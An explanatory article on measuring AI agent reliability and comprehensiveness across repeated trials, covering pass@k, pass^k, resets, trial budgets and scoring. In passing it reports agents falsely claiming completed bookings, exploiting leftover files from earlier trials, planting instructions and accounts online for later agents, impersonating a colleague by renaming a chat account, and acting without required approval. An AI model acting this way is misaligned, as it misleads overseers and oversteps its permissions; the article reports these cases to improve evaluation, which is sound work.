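# Reliability and comprehensiveness: summarising repeated trials of AI agents across environments

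## What repeated trials record

Evaluators test an AI agent by giving it a task and checking whether it succeeds. An agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, so careful evaluators repeat each task several times. The results form a table of passes and failures, which can be summarised by reliability or comprehensiveness. Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats a task. Comprehensiveness is the share of tasks it can solve at all, even if only once in several attempts. Two agents with the same average score can differ sharply on both. An airline that wants every customer handled correctly cares mostly about reliability, while a security team that uses an agent to look for weaknesses, and can confirm each finding, may care more about comprehensiveness.

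### Agents, environments and trials

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, using tools where needed to reach specific goals. Most of today's agents consist of a large language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program that passes the model information, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program a harness and treats "an agent" as the model and harness working together. A test score therefore applies only to the combination tested, and a developer who changes the harness needs to test again even if the model stays the same.

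*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests an agent at an airline's service desk. The agent has 13 tools for working with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of the tools can change the database. It also has a policy document with rules on baggage, payment, changes and cancellations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one case the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the rules forbid, so the agent must refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the single correct end state, which the researchers specified beforehand, and that the agent gave the customer any information the case requires. The attempt passes if both checks succeed.

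The program inspects the database because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic points out that a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the database check can still miss policy violations, since an agent could process a return without the customer's required explicit confirmation and leave the database in the correct state.

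The customer, the request, the starting contents of the database, the rules and the goal together make up one environment, which is a test situation with a fixed starting state and goal. (The OECD's definition uses the word more loosely, for the agent's surroundings in general.) Many papers use "task" or "instance" instead. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 environments in this sense. A trial, or run, is one complete attempt by the agent in an environment. Before each trial the evaluator restores the starting state, so that a seat the agent booked in one trial is free again in the next. After each trial a grader, which may be a program, a language model or a person, marks it as a pass or a fail.

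Repeated trials in an unchanged environment can end differently. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day, with language models playing their coworkers. A run passes only if the agent passes every check. In one environment the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show along with an advertiser's slot. The agent must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The best agent in the study passed every check on one of its three runs. On the other two it offered the airtime without approval, and on one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer. An evaluator who stopped after one run would have recorded either a pass or a failure, depending on which run came first.

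Much of this variation arises because language models choose each piece of text partly at random, and a small difference early in a trial can lead to a different plan later on. Evaluators can in theory remove this randomness by turning a setting called temperature down to zero, but in practice results still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. At temperature zero, one agent still solved from 18.2% to 21.4% of the problems, depending on the run. Floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests both contribute to the remaining variation.

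### The results table

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent in M environments and runs n trials in each. The results table has M rows, one per environment, and n columns, one per trial, with a pass or a fail in each cell. For each environment, c is the number of passes. An environment with the results pass, fail, pass, pass, fail has n = 5 and c = 3.

The observed success rate in that row is c/n, or 60%. It estimates p, the agent's true chance of success on any one trial in that environment, which nobody can observe directly. Running more trials can change the observed rate but not p. The two can differ noticeably when n is small. An agent with p = 0.5 gets exactly three passes in five trials about 31% of the time, and so does an agent with p = 0.7. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use separate symbols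 for the true chance and the observed rate.

The remaining letter, k, is the number of attempts a measure covers, which depends on how someone plans to use the agent. For a person who would let an agent try three times, k = 3, even if the evaluator ran ten trials. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an environment succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over environments. The other letters vary between papers. Bjarnason and colleagues write N for the number of tasks and m for the number of runs, whereas Milletarì and Kundu write M for the number of instances and N for the number of trials in each.

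Three invented agents, A, B and C, each pass 25 of 50 trials, with five trials in each of ten environments. The upper part of the table gives c for every environment, and the lower part summarises the columns.

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
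| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Successes in 50 trials** | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Mean success rate** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Environments solved at least once** | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| **Environments solved every time** | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The mean success rate, also called pass@1, is the average of c/n over the environments. It is 50% for all three agents, so it does not distinguish them. Agent A always succeeds in half of the environments and never in the other half. Agent B succeeds in some but not all of its trials in every environment. Agent C always solves two environments, never solves another two, and solves the remaining six in only some trials.

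In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judge an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks far more manageable than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. An operator who has learned which five environments Agent A fails in can send that work to a person, but can't divide the work this way with Agent B. But someone who can recognise a correct result and discard the rest could complete all ten environments by rerunning Agent B, and only five with Agent A.

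None of this is visible with a single trial per environment (n = 1), because the share of environments solved at least once, the share solved every time and the mean success rate are then equal. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers still run the agent once per task and report the fraction solved as pass@1.

Real agents tend to look like Agent C. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which rates agents by how long their tasks take a human expert, describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In CoworkerBench, the best agent passes 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it solves 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every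 time can be wider with more trials. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent for operating desktop software solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% on all ten.

Real trials also produce equal totals from different results on individual tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, three models each passed 451 of 555 tasks in the same round, but only 34 of each model's 104 failures were common to all three. The same thing happens between rounds of one model. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed result, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

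### What the two words mean

From here on, reliability means how dependably an agent succeeds when it repeats the same environment. It is measured for each row of the results table before being averaged over rows. Agent A is perfectly reliable in environments 1 to 5, as far as five trials can show, but not reliable at all in environments 6 to 10, because consistent failure does not count as reliability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, also distinguishes reliability in a fixed environment from robustness, which is success when someone changes the conditions.

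Other authors define reliability differently. METR uses the word for a success rate. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time, and it calls that percentage a level of reliability. The three invented agents tie under this definition. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a stricter standard, the probability that every run of the same task succeeds, which gives Agent A 50%, Agent B 0% and Agent C 20%.

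Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistent outcomes reflects only how much the trials of each task agree. They double each task's observed success rate, subtract one, square the result and average over tasks. A task on which all trials agree scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0. Agent A gets 1, Agent C about 0.55 and Agent B 0.04. An agent that failed all 50 trials would also get 1, so a high score does not mean that the agent can do the work. The measure is still useful because a company has a problem if its agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two, whichever answer is correct.

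Reliability also has a statistical sense, in which it is a property of the test. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the term for the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between agent configurations rather than chance differences between runs of the same configuration. Averaging over repeated runs raises this kind of reliability without making any agent more dependable.

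Comprehensiveness, which some authors call coverage, is the share of the M environments that the agent solves in at least one trial. Over five trials it is 50% for Agent A, 100% for Agent B and 80% for Agent C. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a study of agents on capture-the-flag exercises (security puzzles with a hidden token to find), reports the number of tasks solved in at least one trial as "Success (max)".

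Comprehensiveness can also apply within a single environment. *Incalmo* (2025) tests a system that attacks simulated computer networks to find their weaknesses. Each network holds several critical assets, such as important machines or sensitive files, and the system's comprehensiveness is the share of these assets that it obtains in at least one of five trials. If one trial yields assets 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, another yields 3, 4 and 5, and the remaining trials add nothing new, the share is 50%. We call this share goal completeness here. It can be very low even when reliability is perfect, because *Incalmo* counts a trial as successful once the system has any critical asset. A system that took the same one asset out of ten in all five trials would have five successes and a goal completeness of 10%.

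Comprehensiveness should be reported with the number of trials, because further trials can add environments to the list of those solved at least once but can never remove any. Agent C's two blank rows might represent environments it cannot solve or ones it has only a small chance of solving. If p = 0.1, the agent fails all five trials 59% of the time.

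## Setting up the trials

An agent's true chance of success in an environment, p, depends on what the evaluator keeps the same between trials, how much work each trial allows, and what counts as a pass. Evaluators make these choices before they compute any numbers, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### What stays fixed and what varies

Milletarì and Kundu fix the agent's model, its harness and the setup of the environment. The success rate p averages over any other variation between runs, such as a simulated user's replies. In τ-bench, for example, the language model playing the customer can phrase the same request differently in each trial, so p is the agent's success rate across the phrasings the customer model tends to produce.

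Evaluators usually fix the prompts, the tools and the starting state, and let text sampling and server timing vary. They can either fix or vary the wording of the request, and the choice changes what "repeatable" means. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. If each trial uses one of the two at random, p is 60%, and two trials both succeed 36% of the time. If one wording is picked at random and used for both trials, they both succeed 81% of the time with the better wording and 9% with the worse one, which averages 45%. The chance of at least one success is 84% when the wording is picked separately for each trial and 75% when it is shared. The mean success rate is 60% in both designs. Random wording suits a company whose customers ask for the same thing in different ways, and fixed wording suits a scheduled job that sends the same text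 every night.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed such conditions separately for agents that operate desktop software, with three runs per task. Cosmetic changes to the computer's surroundings lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting each request to spell out what the grader would check had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's share to 57.6% and Claude's to 67.3%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from vague requests. However, the researchers took the clarifications from the grading scripts, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

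Some benchmarks vary the environment on purpose. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, keeps the task, the agent's code and its budget the same within each group of four trials, but in tasks with a launcher, each trial has a spring of a different stiffness, from 22 to 28 newtons per metre. An agent that fails one of the four trials may have been unlucky, or it may always fail with that spring. Four trials of this kind measure robustness as well as reliability, and an evaluator who wants to separate the two has to run several trials with each spring.

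Other differences are accidental. Microsoft (2026) tested whether agents would choose its cloud service, Azure, when the prompt named no provider, but ran the test under a user called "azureuser". File paths containing that name can sway an agent's choice. Computing resources can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the best- and worst-resourced setups. An evaluator should record such details as part of the starting state.

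### How much a fixed agent varies

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check the repair.

The researchers combined three models with two harnesses to make six agents. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. One harness, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote, so none of the models could have trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview did train with it. Each agent attempted all 500 problems ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature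 zero, where the model always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The table gives the mean percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
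| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Across twelve sets of ten runs, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change could report a three-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

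Results on individual problems are much less stable than these averages. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym averages 34.4%, but it would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

Four of the six agents varied more at temperature zero, and none varied less. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to make results repeatable may not make them more repeatable, and may measure a weaker agent than the one people use.

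Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of transcripts token by token to find where runs first differed. With nano-agent, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, and each new difference changes what it is likely to write next.

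In one case, Qwen3-32B had to make a page-numbering class in Django, a Python web framework, work with Python's usual loops. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. The runs had many later chances to differ, so this pair alone can't prove that token 94 decided the outcome, but it shows that a trivial change of phrasing can precede a different first action.

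Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with server software whose output does not depend on which other requests it is processing. A small Qwen model still solved 29.3% of desktop tasks on an average run but 16.6% in all three runs. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by about five points for two other models and fell by about as much for Qwen. Keeping the agent's plan the same across runs did not remove the variation either.

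The three KTH models are much weaker than today's best models, so the exact spreads may not apply to newer agents. Scores vary less for an agent that solves nearly every problem, since a problem with p close to 1 almost always gives the same result.

### Independence and resets

The usual formulas for repeated attempts assume that trials within an environment are independent, meaning that the result of one trial does not change the chance of success in the next. If each trial succeeds with probability p, all k trials succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that always passes in an easy environment and always fails in a hard one does not violate this assumption, because p can differ between environments.

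Leftover files can make the trials dependent. Suppose p = 0.5, and a successful trial leaves behind a finished answer that the next trial can copy. The second trial then always succeeds after a success and succeeds half the time after a failure. Both trials succeed 50% of the time instead of 25%, and the mean success rate over the two rises from 50% to 62.5%. The chance of at least one success stays at 75%, so the leftover files inflate reliability but don't change comprehensiveness. Useful clues left by failed trials would raise comprehensiveness.

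Agents have used material left over from earlier trials. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history of code from earlier trials. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, one agent in the institute's tests left instructions and accounts on the public internet that later agents found and used. Trials can also be linked without any leftover material, for example when a shared machine runs short of memory, causing several trials to fail together.

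Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested how one run can affect the next by replaying fixed actions without a model. Run A sent a local service a request to change a stored value, and the service made the change after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Run B then started with fresh task files but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, A's late change replaced the value B needed, so B failed when it would otherwise have passed. The other 50 pairs had no delay, so B's setup overwrote A's change. No pair was affected when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for A's change to finish and then restored and checked the service. The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in real benchmarks.

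The same delay can also make the grading of run A inaccurate. Grading as soon as the actions stopped gave 50 passes out of 200, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200. An evaluator therefore needs to wait for unfinished operations to complete before grading a trial, and reset for the next one only after grading.

Published descriptions of agent benchmarks often leave unclear whether runs are separate. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents of ten benchmarks and found explicit statements of what is reset or deliberately kept for eight of them. They found explicit evidence for treating runs as separate for only three, and no mention of what happens to unfinished operations for six. One reviewer classified the documents, and the benchmarks' private software may have safeguards that the documents don't mention.

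A reset between trials must restore everything the agent can change, as well as clear its conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited for a reply. Nobody restored the account name, so a new agent started on the same chat server would face a different environment from the one the first agent faced.

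When a full reset is impossible, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between runs or counting the connected runs as one unit. For example, to test a personal assistant that keeps its files and memory from day to day, an evaluator could run several separate copies for a week each and count each copy's week as one trial.

### Retries with memory

People who use agents often let them try again while they can still see the failed attempt. Such a retry is not a fresh trial, even if the evaluator restores the environment perfectly, because the agent has changed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, measured the difference for agents that control a simulated robot arm.

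LEAF has 40 tasks with three versions of each, and every task contains a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, a card lies flat on a board and is too thin for the gripper to pick up from above, so the agent has to slide it to the edge of the board and grasp the part that sticks out. An agent gets up to three attempts. In 34 of the tasks, the evaluator resets the scene to exactly the same layout and trap after a failure. Then either the same agent continues with its full history, or a fresh agent takes over with no information about the failure. Both conditions share the same first attempt, so any difference between them comes from the retries.

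On these 34 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 45% of the versions at the first attempt. Given three attempts, it solved 62% without memory and 86% with memory. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 44% to 58% without memory and 79% with it. Memory also helped the weaker models, adding 12.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Xie and colleagues then tested what the memory contributed. Opus 5.5 had failed 57 first attempts. Fresh agents recovered 14 of them within two retries, and agents with the full history recovered 36. Agents given only the camera images and verdicts from earlier attempts recovered 22, and adding the robot's status reports raised this to 29. So much of the benefit came from information about the scene that the first attempt had uncovered.

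In the remaining six tasks, the agent must also repair a disturbance, such as an item knocked off a tray. A reset would erase the disturbance, so the next attempt starts from the scene as the agent left it.

LEAF probably shows memory at its most useful, because its designers built the tasks so that repeating the first approach would fail. Memory can also do harm. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six attempts at each of 100 shopping goals in a simulated online store. GPT-5.4 nano reached 39 goals when it retried without memory and 55 when it carried forward written reflections on its failures. GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 50 without memory but only 39 when it kept a running sheet of notes. An agent that misdiagnoses a failure can keep acting on the wrong explanation, while a fresh attempt may find a different product by chance and succeed.

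Three attempts without memory estimate pass@3, while three attempts with memory measure how well an agent does when it can learn between tries, so the two results need separate labels. The version with memory may be closer to how people will use the agent. Both studies stop at the first success, so neither can show whether an agent would succeed again. To measure reliability, an evaluator has to keep running trials after the agent passes.

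### The budget for each trial

A trial needs a limit because an agent that gets stuck may never finish. The agent that renamed its chat account then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues count 98 actions and 22 minutes in that run but only two changes to outside systems. Evaluators can set the limit in tool calls, tokens, minutes or money, and each unit can end a trial at a different point.

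The choice can matter a lot when the total budget is fixed. Suppose an evaluator can use 120 tool calls in each of two environments. In the first, the right approach takes 20 calls. The agent picks it 40% of the time and never recovers from a wrong choice. The second needs 100 calls of steady work, which the agent completes correctly 70% of the time. The table shows the chance of solving each environment at least once.

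| | One trial of 120 calls | Four trials of 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with a short solution | 40% | 87% |
| Environment with a long solution | 70% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 44% |

Short trials are better when success depends on a lucky start, since each trial gives the agent another chance at one, but long trials are better when the work is long or the agent can correct its own mistakes. In LEAF, 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes included an error that the agent repaired, and shorter trials could have turned some of those successes into failures.

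Limits also make published scores harder to compare. In the KTH study, nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per run and R2E-Gym allowed 100. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The harnesses differed in other ways too, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from the limit.

The evaluator should also say whether the limit is part of the task. "Solve this within 30 actions" tests speed as well as ability. If the limit exists only to save money, an agent that reaches it might have passed in a longer trial.

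### What counts as success

Many environments have several goals, and the evaluator must decide whether a pass requires all of them or any one. Suppose two agents, D and E, each run five trials in an environment with three goals. Agent D reaches all three goals in two trials and none in the other three. Agent E reaches the same single goal in every trial.

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if any goal counts | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
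| Passes if all goals are required | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Goal completeness over five trials | 100% | 33% |

Agent E is perfectly reliable under the any-goal rule but never succeeds under the all-goals rule. The any-goal rule makes sense for an attack on a computer network, where one stolen file may be serious damage. For a refund, the evaluator should require every goal, because an agent that verifies the customer but never sends the money has not done the job.

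Real results can vary just as much depending on what is measured. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on AI research projects that each consist of several sub-tasks. Its agent beat the best existing method on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs, or 6.7%. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and on every project more than 80% of its tool calls ran without error. All three figures come from the same runs, and someone who saw only the last might think the agent was close to succeeding.

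Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that completes most of the work is better than one that fails immediately. An evaluator who records each goal separately in every trial can calculate both partial credit and a clear pass-or-fail result from the same data. Choosing the main scoring rule before seeing the results is still important, because afterwards it is easy to pick the more flattering one.

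### The procedure in order

1. Write down the exact agent: the model version, prompts, harness, tools and temperature. Use the settings that people will use in practice.
2. Save the starting state of each environment, including user names, file paths and computing resources. List what may vary between trials, and decide whether the wording of the request is on that list.
3. Choose the success criterion and the moment at which the grader will apply it. Run a known correct solution to confirm that the environment can be passed and that the grader accepts it.
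4. Set a limit for each trial, then choose the number of environments, M, and the number of trials in each, n.
5. Test the reset by running a few trials in different orders. If the results depend on the order, some state is probably passing from one trial to another.
6. Start each trial with a fresh agent that has no memory of earlier ones. When it stops, let unfinished operations settle, grade the result, restore the starting state and check that the restoration worked.
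7. Complete all n trials in every environment, including those where the agent has already succeeded. Enter each verdict in the results table, and save the transcript and the result for each goal.
8. If retries with memory are also of interest, run them separately and keep their results in another table.

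## Measuring reliability in each environment

Measuring reliability starts with the observed rates in the rows of the results table. Each rate, c/n, estimates the agent's chance of success in one environment. Most published results combine these rates into a single number, and the choice of number determines which agent looks more dependable.

### From rows to a summary

Each task's success rate is useful even before the rates are combined. Yao and colleagues ran one agent at least 40 times on each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and sorted the tasks by success rate. They then reread every task the agent rarely or never solved, in case the instructions were ambiguous.

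Comparing two agents row by row can also reveal losses that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 507 tasks from five areas of business, before and after extra training. The mean success rate rose in every area, and in banking support it went from 48% to 62%. But while the success rate rose on 291 individual tasks, it fell on 126. The researchers' test found that about 160 of these changes were too large to put down to chance. A company could get worse results from the retrained model, despite its higher average, if customers mostly send the kinds of request on which the success rate fell.

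In the mean success rate, a gain in one environment offsets an equal loss in another. An evaluator who can't accept that trade could instead report the success rate in the agent's weakest environment, which is its lowest c/n in the table. This is 0% for Agents A and C and 40% for Agent B. However, when there are many environments, the lowest rate is often lowest just by chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success in each of ten environments. With five trials in each, there is a 95% chance that at least one environment shows a rate of 60% or less.

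The share of environments solved every time depends on the number of trials. In an environment with p = 0.9, an agent passes all of five trials 59% of the time, but all of ten trials only 35% of the time. An evaluator who runs more trials will therefore tend to report a lower share for the same agent. Pass^k avoids this problem by fixing k, the number of attempts that must all succeed, separately from n, the number of trials run.

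### How pass^k works

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which falls quickly as k grows. With p = 0.9, eight attempts all succeed only 43% of the time. For a 90% chance that all eight succeed, p has to be almost 0.99.

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator has to estimate p^k from the trials. Take an environment with the results pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, and let k = 2. There are ten ways to pick two of the five trials, and three of those pairs contain only passes. The estimate is therefore 3/10, or 30%. The general formula is

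C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The top of the fraction counts the groups of k trials that all passed, and the bottom counts every group of k. If there are fewer than k passes, the estimate is zero. The formula needs at least k trials.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p^k on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. For k = 2, any two different trials are independent, so both pass with probability p². This holds for every pair, so the expected share of pairs in which both pass is also p².

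The evaluator calculates the estimate for each environment and then averages the estimates. For Agent C and k = 2, the ten estimates are 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and four zeros. They add up to 3.6, so pass^2 is 0.36. The table gives the results for all three agents.

| k | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
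| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

When k = 1, pass^k is the mean success rate. When k = n, it is the share of environments solved every time. Agent A's score stays level as k increases because its successes are all in environments where it never fails. Agent B's score drops to zero at k = n because it fails at least once in every environment.

The order of averaging and raising to the fifth power matters. Averaging first gives 0.5^5, or about 3%, for all three agents. This is the chance that five customers all succeed when each brings a request drawn at random from the ten environments. Pass^5 is the chance that all five succeed when they bring the same randomly chosen request. A business with varied requests can calculate its chance of an unbroken run of successes from the mean alone, but it needs pass^k to find out whether failures recur on the same requests.

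### Why the shortcut runs high

Replacing p with the observed rate and calculating (c/n)^k can overestimate reliability. In an environment with three passes in five trials and k = 2, this gives 36% instead of the unbiased estimate of 30%. Averaged over Agent C's ten environments, it gives 0.39, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27 for k = 2 to 5, all higher than the corresponding unbiased estimates.

One reason, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, is that the shortcut can count the same trial more than once. Suppose an agent passes one trial and fails another. No pair of different trials contains two passes, but the shortcut gives (1/2)² = 25% because it also counts the one pass paired with itself.

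The other reason is that raising a rate to a power inflates the estimate after lucky results more than it lowers it after unlucky ones. Suppose p = 0.5, so the true chance of two successes is 25%, and the evaluator runs two trials. A quarter of the time both trials fail and the shortcut gives 0%. Half the time one passes and it gives 25%, and a quarter of the time both pass and it gives 100%. The average is 37.5%. The unbiased estimate gives 0%, 0% and 100% in the same three cases, which averages 25%.

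The two methods differ most when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents at PayPal, gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten trials. For k = 8, the unbiased estimate is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials contains no failure. The shortcut gives 16.8%. The table shows how both estimates change with the number of successes.

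| Successes in 10 trials | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If p is 0.8, the true chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%. The shortcut gives exactly this figure when the agent passes eight times, but the agent will sometimes pass nine or ten times, and over many repetitions the shortcut averages 28.7%. The unbiased estimate averages the correct 16.8%, but it is 0% or 2.2% most of the time and 100% about one time in nine. Neither method is very useful here for estimating reliability in a single environment.

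A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a sign that the trials provide little information about the chance of k successes in a row. Any two groups of eight chosen from the same ten trials share at least six of them, so the 45 groups are far from independent. Agarwal and colleagues take the 2.2% to mean that eight users in a row have a 2.2% chance of a good experience, which is too strong. Eight successes in ten trials would be unremarkable for an agent with p = 0.6, which has a 1.7% chance of eight successes in a row, or for one with p = 0.9, which has a 43% chance. An evaluator who wants to measure reliability over eight attempts should run many more than ten trials in each environment. Averaging over many environments also helps, since the errors in individual rows partly cancel out.

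The PayPal study's results come from 16 trials of each combination of task and simulated customer. The customers had different personalities, such as impatient or anxious. Two tasks that involved moving money succeeded every time. When customers asked whether a payment could be refunded, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 trials (88% or 94%), depending on the customer, which gives a pass^8 of 0.23 or 0.50. One extra failure cuts the pass^8 estimate by about half, so this difference between customers could easily be chance.

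### pass^k on τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Researchers who tested models on programming problems already used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually has one chance to help each customer, and it must serve the next customer with the same request equally well.

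The best agent in the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and succeeded in about 61% of retail trials, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Pass^8 would have been only 2% if the agent had had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the others. The agent was between these extremes, since it could do some tasks dependably and many others only sometimes.

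Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has since added voice and knowledge tests and corrected many of the original tasks. In the knowledge test, the agent handles customer support for a fictional bank with 698 documents, and the average task requires information from about 19 of them. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), leading models now regularly succeed in more than 80% of trials in the older airline, retail and telecoms tests, but the bank test is much harder.

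| Model on the banking tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 divided by pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that, after the agent succeeds on a randomly chosen task, three more attempts at that task would all succeed. GPT-5.5 succeeded more often and was also more likely to repeat a success. Sierra tested the later models with a standard set of search tools, so part of the improvement may come from the harness.

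More recent models have higher averages. On *τ³-Banking*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The leaderboard gives a single score for each model and doesn't report pass^k. With an average of 51.3%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7%, if every task has the same chance of success, to 51.3%, if the model always solves the same tasks.

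### Outcome consistency

Both the mean and pass^k reward success. Outcome consistency, the measure of agreement between trials that Rabanser and colleagues developed at Princeton University, does not. It is the average over environments of

(2c/n − 1)².

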